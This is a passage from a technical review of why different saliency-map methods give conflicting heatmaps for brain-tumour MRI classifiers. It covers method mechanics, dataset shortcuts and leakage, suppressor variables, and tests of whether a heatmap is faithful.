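Where the tumour falls on the grid can change the heatmap a lot. Suppose the tumour is a square 28 pixels wide, centred on a cell, and only that cell is hot. Enlarging the grid spreads the heat over a square 64 pixels wide, with 47% of it inside the tumour. If the tumour is instead centred on the corner where four cells meet, and all four are equally hot, only 19% of the heat is inside the tumour. The network responds in the right place in both cases, and the difference between them can come from moving the head 16 pixels horizontally and 16 pixels vertically.

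The coarse grid can't explain all of the stray heat. For a tumour of this size, 19% would be an energy ratio of about 12, twice the best ratio that Asare measured. Another likely cause is that each cell draws on much more of the scan than the 32 by 32 pixels it covers, because every layer mixes information from neighbouring areas. The evidence behind a hot cell may therefore lie outside the area it covers.

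The problem can be worse in three dimensions. Blake and colleagues cite a DenseNet brain MRI network whose last convolutional layer was a grid of 3 by 3 by 3 cells, stretched over a cube 120 points wide. The heatmap therefore had 27 values, each covering 64,000 points, and they describe it as too coarse for clinical use.

### Different heatmaps from the same layer

Grad-CAM++, EigenCAM and HiResCAM can all use the same layer as Grad-CAM, but they combine its values differently. A made-up layer with two feature maps, each with two cells, one over the tumour and one over the scalp, shows how much this can change the map.

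| | Tumour | Scalp |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1, value | 1 | 4 |
| Feature map 1, slope | −5 | 3 |
| Feature map 2, value | 2 | 1 |
| Feature map 2, slope | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the glioma score is the sum of each value times its slope. The tumour contributes −5 + 2 = −3 and the scalp contributes 12 + 1 = 13, so the score is 10 and all the support for glioma comes from the scalp.

Grad-CAM averages the slopes first, which gives the first feature map a weight of −1 and the second a weight of 1. The tumour gets −1 + 2 = 1, and the scalp gets −4 + 1 = −3, which becomes zero. The heatmap is wrong, although it looks perfect because it highlights only the tumour. The next table compares the methods, with each heatmap rescaled to a maximum of 1.

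| Method | Tumour | Scalp |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM with positive slopes only (close to Grad-CAM++) | 0.5 | 1 |
| EigenCAM | 0.4 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 1 |

HiResCAM gets this example right because it multiplies each value by its own slope before adding the results. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, prove that this gives each cell's exact contribution in any convolutional network whose last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The proof doesn't show which pixels influenced each cell.

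In chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for one network's predictions of lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. On everyday photographs, crowd workers usually judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and better focused on the object than HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM's highlights also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects, although only HiResCAM had a proof of faithfulness.

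For many common networks, switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM makes no difference. ResNets and DenseNets average each feature map just before their final layer, so the slope is the same in every cell of a map, and averaging the slopes, as Grad-CAM does, changes nothing. Blake and colleagues used a network based on ResNet-50. If it kept this averaging step, the two methods would give identical heatmaps at its last convolutional layer.

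*Grad-CAM++* (2017) aims to highlight all relevant parts of an object equally. It ignores negative slopes and gives each remaining slope its own weight:

$$w^c_k=\sum_i\sum_j a^{kc}_{ij}\,\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

Lerma and Lucas ran a standard network on 10,000 photographs and found that nearly all of the weights $a^{kc}_{ij}$ were close to 0.5, so Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative slopes removed. But a few weights were enormous, with extremes of about −1.4 million and 560,000, because the formula divides by a number that can be close to zero.

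Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differed tenfold on Swin-V2-S in Asare's study, possibly because Grad-CAM++ ignores negative slopes. Grad-CAM gives a negative weight to a feature map that counts against glioma overall, while Grad-CAM++ usually gives it a positive weight or none. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Swin-V2-S.

EigenCAM computes its heatmap from the layer's values, without using slopes or the class score. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, find the first principal component of these values, which is the single pattern that best summarises them, and show how strongly each cell expresses it. A scan therefore gets the same heatmap whether the class to be explained is glioma or meningioma. *Eigen-CAM* presents this as a strength, because the heatmap can still locate an object that the network has misclassified. It also means that EigenCAM can't show why a network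 chose one class over another. In *CAManim* (2023), EigenCAM highlighted the dog in a photograph when the class to be explained was the cat.

### Grad-CAM on transformers

A transformer stores a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image. Many transformers also have a class token, which gathers information from the patches and isn't tied to any location. To apply Grad-CAM, researchers arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat them like the cells of a convolutional layer.

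The last layer can't always be used to make a heatmap. In ViT-L/16, the final classifier uses only the class token, so changing the patch tokens at that point can't affect the score. Every slope is zero, and the heatmap would be blank. Asare therefore used the second-to-last layer, where the patch tokens can still influence the class token.

DINOv2-L's classifier uses both the class token and the average of the patch tokens. Asare applied Grad-CAM to the final patch tokens, where the slopes reflect only the averaged part, so the heatmap misses anything that reaches the score through the class token. Occlusion captures the effect of both, which may be one reason it put far more heat in the tumour than Grad-CAM did on this network. Coarse cells don't explain the difference, because the DINOv2-L grid has 16 by 16 cells of only 196 pixels each.

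Grad-CAM put 33% to 42% of its heat near the image border on ViT-L/16, DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448. If the border is a strip one tenth of the image's width on every side, it covers 36% of the area, so a uniform heatmap would put 36% of its heat there. In that case, the shares would suggest diffuse heatmaps more than a strong preference for the border, though they would still differ sharply from those for the other three networks.

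Some of the border heat might come from how large transformers store information. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that some patch tokens have unusually large values and proposed that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. When the researchers tested this by classifying images from a single token, the unusually large tokens gave much higher accuracy than ordinary ones. According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), a small set of neurons creates these tokens, which tend to appear in uniform background. A brain scan has plenty of uniform background, so a hot patch near the border might contain information about the tumour that the network has moved there.

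This explanation is unproven for Asare's networks, and there are reasons to doubt it. For DINOv2-L and MedSigLIP-448, Asare used tokens after a normalisation step that removes most differences in size, so a storage token would have to stand out in some other way. Storage tokens may also be too rare to produce a broad band of heat. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the largest 2% of tokens as outliers, or only about five of the 256 patches in DINOv2-L.

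Researchers could test the idea by adding registers, extra tokens that give the network somewhere else to store such information. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* shows how to add them without retraining. If the border heat then disappeared, storage tokens would be a likely cause. But a cleaner map would not necessarily be more faithful. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) found that registers tidy up attention maps, which show how strongly the class token draws on each patch, but that in large networks these maps still don't accurately show how the network uses local detail.

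### Superpixels and chance in LIME

LIME hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a simple formula to the network's outputs, giving more weight to altered copies that resemble the original:

$$f\approx w_0+\sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Every pixel in superpixel $j$ gets the fitted weight $w_j$ as its heatmap value.

The superpixels limit what LIME can show. Blake and colleagues counted about 40 per slice, so the average superpixel covers 2.5% of the image, more than the average tumour in Asare's study. They found that the superpixels were generally larger than the relevant anatomy and didn't follow anatomical boundaries. If a superpixel contains half of the tumour and some healthy tissue, LIME gives both the same colour. Sometimes the division works well, and Blake and colleagues saw LIME trace parts of irregular tumours that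 the other tools missed.

The number of altered copies matters too. Forty superpixels allow about a trillion combinations, of which LIME tries 1,000 by default and Asare tried 300. Suppose each superpixel is hidden half the time, and the rest of the alterations make the output vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Ignoring the extra weight for similar copies, the chance error in a superpixel's weight is roughly

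$$\text{standard error}\approx\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With $\sigma=0.2$ and $n=300$, the standard error is 0.023. Even if none of the 40 superpixels had any effect, the largest weight would typically be about 0.05 by chance. A superpixel that changes the output by 0.03 could therefore easily rank below one that has no effect. With 2,000 copies, the standard error falls to 0.009, and the true effect would usually stand out.

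Blake and colleagues also point out that many of LIME's altered copies hide the same superpixels. LIME needs this repetition, because it can only estimate a superpixel's effect by hiding it many times in different combinations with others. A bigger concern is that the results can change between runs. They cite work on microscope slides in which LIME gave different results for the same image even with the same random seed, the number that is supposed to make a random draw repeatable.

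### Random masks in RISE

RISE doesn't use superpixels. It draws a coarse random pattern of visible and hidden cells, enlarges it into a mask with soft edges, and multiplies the scan by the mask. After doing this many times, it gives each pixel a total based on the network's output whenever that pixel was visible:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(x)$$

Here $I$ is the scan and $M_i$ is one of $N$ masks, each equal to 1 where the scan is fully visible and 0 where it is hidden. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $p$ is the average share of the scan that stays visible.

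The formula assumes that every pixel is visible about equally often. Suppose 2,000 masks each hide 10% of the image on average, and the network's tumour score is 1 every time. A pixel hidden by 200 of the masks gets a value of 1, while a pixel that is never hidden gets 2,000/1,800, or 1.11. After rescaling, the second pixel is bright red, although neither pixel had any effect on the score.

This could explain the heat at the front of the head in the RISE heatmaps of Blake and colleagues. Their masks hid only about 10% of the image and almost never covered that area, and the network still classified most masked slices as tumours. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so every slice had the same gap in coverage. They expect another seed to move the heat but didn't test this. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of times it was visible would fix the made-up example. For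 a real network whose output rarely changes, the masks would also need to hide more of the scan, because otherwise the outputs reveal little about which regions matter.

SHAP is similarly short of samples, because an exact calculation would need every combination of pixels. The version that Blake and colleagues used reduces the computation by dividing credit among groups of pixels. Its heatmap can't be finer than the smallest group, so it may spread a small tumour's credit over the surrounding tissue.

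### One heatmap or one for each sequence

Methods also differ in whether they treat the MRI sequences separately. In *One Map Does Not Fit All*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2021) ran 16 methods on a network that grades gliomas from four sequences. Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and feature permutation, which swaps values between scans, each gave a single heatmap for all four sequences. The other methods gave a separate one for each.

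A heatmap that combines MRI sequences can hide contributions that cancel out. For example, if the swelling adds 0.5 to the glioma score through FLAIR but subtracts 0.4 through T1, a combined heatmap gives it only 0.1, so it looks unimportant. Separate heatmaps show strong evidence for glioma on FLAIR and against it on T1. The combined and separate heatmaps are all correct, but a surgeon who compared the combined one with the FLAIR one would see a conflict.

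A related problem can arise even with only one sequence. Asare's networks are designed for colour photographs, so each greyscale slice is copied into the red, green and blue channels. For Integrated Gradients, Asare took the absolute value of each channel's attribution before adding the three together. If a pixel's attributions are 0.5, −0.4 and 0, the heatmap shows 0.9. But the three channels are copies of the same slice and always change together, so the pixel's combined contribution is only 0.1. Adding the attributions before taking the absolute value would avoid this exaggeration.

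### From numbers to colours

The last steps before a reader sees a heatmap can change which regions stand out. Suppose a method scores the rim of a tumour 0.6, the dark core −0.5, the swelling 0.2, the scalp 0.1 and the air around the head 0. The table shows three common ways to rescale these scores to between 0 and 1.

| Region | Original value | Lowest value set to 0, highest to 1 | Absolute values, divided by the highest | Negative values removed, divided by the highest |
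|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Core | −0.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Swelling | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Scalp | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Air | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

If the software colours only values above 0.5, the first version highlights the rim, swelling and scalp. The second highlights the rim and core, and the third only the rim. The first version also gives a middling value to the air, which contributed nothing.

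The cut-off also changes which regions are highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. With that cut-off, the third version would highlight the rim, swelling and scalp. Asare's 20% cut-off always marks a region of the same size, however weak the heat is.

Because software rescales each image separately, a scan with almost no evidence for a tumour can look as convincing as one with a great deal. A single extreme pixel can also make the rest of the map look weak. If one speck had a value of 6, the rim would drop to a tenth of the scale and almost disappear. Jin and colleagues guard against this by capping the top 1% of values before they remove the negative ones and rescale the rest.

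Studies that compare methods often display positive and negative values differently for each method. Asare's Integrated Gradients heatmaps show absolute values, while the LIME heatmaps keep only positive weights and Grad-CAM removes negative totals as part of its formula. A region that counts against glioma can therefore be bright in the first heatmap and blank in the other two, even if all three methods agree that it does. To find out how much of a disagreement comes from the display, researchers can keep the signs wherever the method provides them, use different colours for positive and negative values, and apply the same scaling and cut-off to every heatmap.

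## Can the disagreement come from the network and its training data?

Two heatmaps can disagree because of what the network has learned, even when they share a baseline, a grid and a colour scale. Some of the evidence a network uses has no single location, and some lies in healthy tissue, so a heatmap with little heat on the tumour may be correct. Attribution methods show such evidence in different ways.

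### Tumour type without the tumour

A network can identify the type of a brain tumour without seeing the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, reached high accuracy on a popular public dataset with no information about the tumour itself. The dataset consists of single slices, and they suggest that the cause lies in how radiologists selected them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues.)

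Pituitary tumours show how this could work. An MRI slice that shows one has to pass through the base of the brain, where the pituitary gland lies. The eye sockets and the shape of the skull are visible clues to that level even when the tumour is covered, so a network can learn to predict a pituitary tumour from the level of the slice.

A tumour's location is a real medical clue, but the level of the slice is a shortcut because it depends on someone having already found the tumour. The two are hard to separate when every slice shows a tumour. *SERA-Net* (2026) reports that a network trained with four random seeds detected 99.7% of pituitary tumours on average, and attributes this to their distinct location. The network may have used the tumour's location, the level of the slice, or both.

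Attribution methods could produce very different heatmaps that seem to conflict, even though they all reflect this one shortcut. Covering one eye socket in an occlusion test may barely change the score, because plenty of other signs of the level remain visible. Grad-CAM may highlight the cells over the most distinctive landmark, while the plain gradient may have values scattered along the edges of the skull.

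### Shortcuts in the Kaggle composite

Asare found that 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6%) in the Kaggle four-class composite had a near-duplicate in the training data. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) reports 79% for a release of almost the same size. Much of the gap arises because Duong, Maswita and colleagues also searched for mirrored and rotated copies. Their first search, which did not detect such copies, linked 47% of the test images to the training data.

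The classes also come from different sources, which gives a network another way to tell them apart. Duong and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only each image's width, height, aspect ratio and colour mode. It separated tumour from no-tumour images with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 75% for always answering "tumour". It could do this because most tumour images are exactly 512 by 512 pixels, while 99% of the no-tumour images are not. A network that resizes its input never receives the original size, but resizing can leave traces, such as blur or a stretched head.

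Another of their classifiers was given only a thumbnail of 8 by 8 pixels and still assigned the right one of four labels 78.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On an image 224 pixels wide, each thumbnail pixel covers 28 by 28 pixels, about the size of the average tumour in Asare's masked images, so the thumbnail can't show any detail of such a tumour. Accuracy was still about 70% after Duong and colleagues had removed the background and standardised the brightness, so the thumbnails probably revealed the viewing plane and the shape of the head.

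Asare tested whether the background contains class information by taking three networks trained on other images, freezing their weights, and training a simple classifier on the features they produced. With whole images the classifier reached 91.5% to 93.8% accuracy. With the brain blanked out, it still reached 84.1% to 88.5%. Some of that accuracy may come from the outline of the blanked-out brain rather than from the background, because the outline shows the viewing plane and the size of the head.

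These results show that a tumour classifier could have used shortcuts, but not that one did. Asare's six fully trained networks scored only 26% to 40% on images without the brain, so they seem to have relied mainly on what was inside the brain. However, they still retained some information about the source of an image. A simple classifier could use their internal values to tell whether a tumour image came from Figshare or SARTAJ with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always naming the more common source.

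BRISC2025, another public collection of brain tumour images, has the same problem as the Kaggle composite. Screening out near-duplicates cut its training set from 4,955 images to 3,781 in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (2026).

Even without duplicates, a network may benefit from having seen other slices of the same patient. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, found no exact duplicates in the Figshare set, but many similar slices from the same patient. They trained four network designs, and accuracy averaged over the three tumour types was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher when a patient's slices could fall in both the training and test data than when they were all kept in one or the other.

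A network may recognise a patient from the skull or the folds of the brain, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight those. It may equally recognise the patient from the tumour, which also appears in neighbouring slices. Li and Oluwadare could not separate recognition of the patient from similarities in anatomy or scanner settings. Inflated accuracy is therefore a reason to take highlighted regions outside the tumour seriously, but it doesn't predict which regions a heatmap will highlight.

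### Brain outlines: a parallel from Alzheimer's disease

Stripping the skull from a scan can itself introduce a misleading cue, though the evidence comes from Alzheimer's disease rather than brain tumours. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained one network design on 990 scans of people with the disease and 990 of people without it. Average accuracy was 71% when the scans included the skull and 82% when they did not.

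The researchers then turned the skull-stripped scans into pure black and white, which destroyed most of the tissue's texture but kept the brain's outline. Networks trained on these scans were still 78% to 82% accurate, depending on the brightness threshold. Their heatmaps were also fairly similar to those of the network trained on ordinary stripped scans, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58. The correlation was only 0.13 for the network trained on ordinary scans with the skull.

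Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on contours introduced by skull-stripping. That may overstate the case, since Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the outline is partly a real sign of the disease. But Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, also found that brain shape can mislead a network that classifies scans from different databases.

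BraTS contains only skull-stripped scans, so if a heatmap highlights the edge of the brain in a glioma study, the classifier could be using the outline rather than the tissue beneath it. A tumour near the surface might also change where the stripping software places that edge. Glioma classifiers may not behave like Alzheimer's classifiers, but it would be easy to train a glioma classifier on scans reduced to pure black and white and measure how much accuracy remains.

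### Signs of a tumour outside the mask

Heat outside the mask can also come from real signs of disease. The skull can't expand, so a growing tumour and its swelling push the rest of the brain aside. The ventricles, which are fluid-filled chambers deep in the brain, may look squeezed or displaced, and the midline between the two halves may bend to one side. Asare notes that a tumour's relationship to the ventricles and the midline can help with diagnosis. Tumour masks, including the "whole tumour" outline, leave out the ventricles and the midline.

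A shifted midline is hard to show on a heatmap because the evidence is the distance it has moved rather than a bright or dark area. The plain gradient would probably highlight the edges of the midline, since slightly brightening one edge and darkening the other looks like a small movement. Occlusion might highlight little, because the uncovered part of the midline still shows the shift. Integrated Gradients, with a healthy version of the same brain as its baseline, could highlight every displaced structure that affects the score, including the ventricles.

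Researchers often treat it as a mistake when a heatmap highlights regions outside the tumour. Esmaeili, Vettukattil and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Machine Interaction in Brain Tumor Localization*, trained three networks to tell slices with a glioma from slices without one, using T2 and FLAIR images of 354 patients. They counted a hit when the hot region of a Grad-CAM heatmap covered more than half of the tumour. The hit rates were 81% for DenseNet-121, 78% for MobileNet and 74% for GoogLeNet. They concluded that the networks classified a considerable number of tumour images by irrelevant features.

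Some of those features may have been relevant, such as swelling, which a network could use wherever the mask left it out. Displaced ventricles are a less likely explanation in this study because all the patients had gliomas, so a slice above or below the tumour could show the same displacement and still count as tumour-free. Displacement would separate the classes much better in the Kaggle composite, where the images without a tumour come from a different collection.

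A large glioblastoma may show a bright rim, swelling and a shifted midline at once. If any one of these signs is enough for the network's prediction, methods can divide the credit among them differently, as they did for the capped score with two signals. Methods should therefore disagree more on large, obvious tumours than on small ones with a single visible sign. A researcher could check this by comparing heatmap agreement with tumour size, provided the measure of agreement doesn't depend on size.

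### Healthy tissue that cancels noise

A region can matter to a network even though it contains no information about the disease. Suppose a network judges a scan from two pixels. The first lies where a tumour would be, and the second lies in healthy tissue on the other side of the brain:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

Here $s$ is 1 if there is a tumour and 0 if not, and $n$ is a brightness shift across the whole scan that has nothing to do with the disease. Zero is the average tumour-free scan, so $n$ is negative when a scan is darker than usual.

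The second pixel alone doesn't help to detect a tumour, because its brightness is equally likely to take any given value with or without one. The first pixel alone is ambiguous. A value of 0.9 could be a tumour in a slightly dark scan or healthy tissue in a very bright one. But the difference between the pixels gives the right answer every time:

$$f=x_1-x_2=s$$

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have pointed out that suppressors cause problems for attribution methods. In a scan with a tumour and $n=0.4$, the pixel values are 1.4 and 0.4, and the methods give the following results.

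| Method | Tumour pixel | Healthy pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley value or occlusion, compared with the average tumour-free scan | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| The same three methods, compared with a healthy version of the same scan | 1 | 0 |
| Change in each pixel per unit of output, measured across many scans | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The first two give weight to the second pixel, which is healthy, because without it the network would mistake a very bright scan for one with a tumour. In the third row, the healthy version has the same brightness shift as the scan, so the second pixel is the same in both and gets no weight. The fourth row describes which pixels vary with the disease, and the second pixel doesn't.

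The healthy pixel's credit can also change sign from scan to scan. In a darker scan with $n=-0.4$, the gradient is still (1, −1), but the second row of the table becomes (0.6, 0.4), so the healthy pixel counts in favour of a tumour.

MRI brightness has no fixed scale, so a real network could well use healthy tissue as a reference in this way. A heatmap that highlights the opposite half of the brain would then be faithful, though a radiologist would probably dismiss it. Although experiments like the one with blanked-out brains can find a shortcut, since a classifier trained only on the shortcut would do well, they can't find a suppressor, because a classifier trained only on the healthy pixel would do no better than chance.

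### Equally accurate networks can use different regions

Suppose the bright rim and the swelling always appear together and with equal strength in the training scans. One network could learn to use only the rim, another only the swelling, and a third the average of the two. All three would give identical outputs on those scans. For a scan where both signals are 1, the credit given to the rim and the swelling would be (1, 0) in the first network, (0, 1) in the second and (0.5, 0.5) in the third. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value would agree exactly on each network, so all of the disagreement would come from the networks.

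Such networks would behave differently on a scan with a bright rim and no swelling, where their scores would be 1, 0 and 0.5. Asare's results suggest that test images from the usual source can hide such differences. On the Kaggle test images, the six networks were within about one percentage point of each other, and no pair differed significantly. Asare then removed near-duplicates from a separate collection, BDNeuro-MRI, and tested the networks on the remaining 1,675 images. ViT-L/16 stayed at 95.0%, but MedSigLIP-448 fell from 95.4% to 77.6%, and 12 of the 15 pairs differed significantly. The networks had evidently learned different things, although accuracy alone can't show which regions they used.

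The most direct comparison of explanations between network designs comes from outside medicine. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained ten variants of each design to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images, then produced heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a masking method. Heatmaps from variants of the same design were typically similar, but agreement between designs was generally weak, even when the designs predicted the ratings about equally well.

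The similarity within a design may be higher here than it would be for tumour classifiers. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the main part of each network and retrained only a small final section, so all ten variants worked from the same features. Most brain tumour studies retrain the whole network, so random differences in training can affect more of what it learns.

Studies of other medical images have found that retraining a whole network can change its heatmaps a great deal. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that heatmaps from two independently trained copies of one design differed considerably for every method it tested. *Visualization approach to assess the robustness of neural networks* (2019) compared explanation masks, which mark the regions a network needs. Retraining on the same data changed the masks about as much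 as retraining on a different split of the data. Both changed them more than switching to another person's scan did.

How much the heatmaps change also depends on the method. In *Signal or noise?* (2026), which concerns recordings of the heart's electrical activity, heatmaps from networks with different random starts correlated at 0.82 on average for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level gradient method. But *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* compared two network designs and found Grad-CAM the most consistent method between them and SmoothGrad among the least. Part of Grad-CAM's consistency could come from its coarse grid, which blurs away small differences between networks.

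For brain tumours, the closest evidence concerns networks that outline metastases, tumours that have spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. *MRI Pulse Sequence Integration for Deep-Learning Based Brain Metastasis Segmentation* (2019) trained four copies of a network from different random starts and measured how strongly each responded to each MRI sequence. It then repeated this with dropout, which randomly withholds information during training. With dropout, the copies were more consistent in how much they relied on each sequence, and they relied about equally on all the sequences except FLAIR. All the copies performed about equally well. The study compared sequences rather than image regions, so two copies could still rely on different parts of the same FLAIR image.

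When researchers retrain brain tumour classifiers with new seeds, they often do so to check accuracy. *BrainFusionNet* (2026), for example, reports accuracies between 99.75% and 99.87% across five training runs. This narrow range suggests that accuracy is stable, but the rim-and-swelling example shows that networks with identical scores can produce completely different heatmaps.

### Separating methods from networks

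To find the source of a disagreement, a researcher can vary either the explanation method or the network and keep the other fixed. If several methods are applied to one trained network, with the same scans and the same output, any differences come from the methods. The researcher can then measure the effect of training by applying one method to several retrained copies of the network. Training other network designs in the same way shows how much the design adds to the disagreement.

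Suppose Grad-CAM and occlusion heatmaps from the same network correlate at 0.3, while Grad-CAM heatmaps from five retrained copies correlate at 0.8. The choice of method then affects the heatmap more than the random start of training does. If the numbers were reversed, the two methods would largely agree on any one network, but another equally accurate copy would give a different heatmap.

Two checks make such correlations easier to interpret. The first is to run methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, several times on one unchanged network, to measure how much heatmaps vary because of the sampling alone. The second is to compare one network's heatmaps across different patients' scans. If these correlate at least as well as two copies' heatmaps of the same scan, a correlation of 0.5 between the copies may reflect only the general shape of a head.

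To compare designs, Re Depaolini and Hasson average the ten heatmaps from each design and then correlate the averages, which reduces the effect of chance in any single training run. But an average can hide differences between networks of the same design. If half the networks use the rim and the other half use the swelling, the average heatmap shows both, though no single network uses both.

The 36 energy ratios in Asare's study roughly indicate what such a comparison could find. On a logarithmic scale, differences between the networks' averages account for about 27% of the variation in the ratios, and differences between the methods' averages for only 2%. The other 71% comes from particular pairings of network and method, and from chance. No method consistently put more heat in the tumour than the others, so a ranking of methods from one network may not hold for another.

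These shares are only a guide, because they have the same limits as the energy ratios. Each network was trained only once, so the 27% also mixes the effect of a network's design with that of its random start. Training each design several times would separate the two effects.

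## How can one test whether a highlighted region is faithful?

Even when researchers know why two heatmaps differ, they still need to test which of them, if either, shows what the network used. The weakest check compares a heatmap with an expert's outline, without testing the network itself. Stronger checks scramble the network, remove the regions that the heatmap highlights, or plant evidence in the scans so that researchers know the right answer in advance.

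### Overlap with the tumour mask

A heatmap is plausible when it highlights the area inside the tumour mask, and some papers assess only plausibility. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025) scores Grad-CAM++ heatmaps by their overlap with tumour masks and treats the scores as a direct measure of the model's internal focus. Three radiologists also rated how much they trusted the predictions and how clear they found the explanations. Neither the overlap scores nor the ratings test which regions the network used to make its predictions.

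Muhammad and Bendechache (2025), in *More than just a heatmap*, call such overlap fidelity, which is another word for faithfulness. Their score, XAlign, combines the share of heat inside the mask, $w$, with a measure $b$ of how closely the edges of the hot region and the tumour match. It then subtracts a penalty for heat outside the mask. With their weights, the formula is

$$\text{XAlign}=0.5\,w+0.4\,b-0.1\,(1-w)=0.6\,w+0.4\,b-0.1$$

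Both $w$ and $b$ compare the heatmap with the mask, and nothing in the formula depends on the network. A heatmap made by colouring in the radiologist's outline by hand would therefore get the maximum score of 0.9.

On two brain scans, Muhammad and Bendechache report 0.34 and 0.36 for SHAP, 0.44 and 0.48 for LIME, and 0.64 both times for Grad-CAM. The heatmaps built into their own network, SpikeNet, scored 0.88 and 0.92. (The last figure is above the formula's maximum, so the published formula alone can't have produced it.)

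SpikeNet makes its heatmap by adding up the most active fifth of the feature maps in its last convolutional layer. It doesn't use the class score, so replacing all the weights after that layer with random numbers wouldn't change the heatmap. The heatmap therefore can't show which features led the network to report a tumour, even though this method had the best "fidelity".

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, give a different reason for rejecting expert outlines as a standard. A network may find patterns that experts have overlooked, and experts may mark features that don't matter. In either case, a correct heatmap would score lower against their outlines.

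### Expert ratings and wrong predictions

Expert ratings are no more reliable. In the study by Jin and colleagues, six neurosurgeons (five residents and one fellow, averaging about three years in the specialty) rated heatmaps for one scan that the network had graded correctly and one that it had graded wrongly. Their agreement was low by Krippendorff's alpha (0.16) and slightly worse than chance by Fleiss' kappa (−0.02).

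Plausibility would still be useful in practice if an odd-looking heatmap warned the doctor that the prediction was wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues devised a score called modality-specific feature importance (MSFI), which gives more weight to the MRI sequences that matter more to the network:

$$\text{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m s_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of the heat on sequence $m$ that lies inside the tumour mask, and $\varphi_m$ is the importance of the tumour region on that sequence, measured as the drop in the network's accuracy when the region is blanked. If contrast-enhanced T1 has an importance of 0.8 and 50% of its heat in the tumour, and FLAIR has 0.2 and 90%, the score is 0.58.

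For 12 of the 16 attribution methods, correctly and wrongly graded scans had significantly different scores. But the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not tell from a single heatmap whether the grade was right. One would expect this if the network often uses the right region but still assigns the wrong grade. A faithful heatmap would then highlight the tumour whether or not the grade was correct.

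### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing heatmaps by altering the network itself. They replace the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compute a new heatmap at each stage. This erases what the network learned about the task, so a heatmap that stays the same can't have been showing it. In their experiments on ordinary images, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed when they randomised the later layers.

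Asare ran this test on Grad-CAM heatmaps of 20 brain scans. The table gives the rank correlation between the original heatmap and the new one, both after scrambling only the final classifier and at the deepest stage of scrambling.

| Network | Classifier scrambled | Deepest stage |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.55 | −0.12 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| ViT-L/16 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
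| DINOv2-L | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Asare concludes that the heatmaps depend on the learned weights. The figures support this, but they don't show that scrambling the weights always produced an unrelated heatmap. A correlation of −0.70 means that the old pattern largely remains, with hot and cold areas swapped. This can happen when a random classifier gives negative weights to the feature maps that previously had the largest positive weights.

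Passing this test is necessary but doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful. In the earlier made-up layer with two feature maps, Grad-CAM highlighted only the tumour, although all the support for glioma came from the scalp. Changing the weights would change that heatmap too, so Grad-CAM would pass despite highlighting the wrong region. Occlusion and LIME pass almost automatically because they compute heatmaps from the network's outputs, which scrambling changes. EigenCAM would fail the first stage by design because it never uses the classifier.

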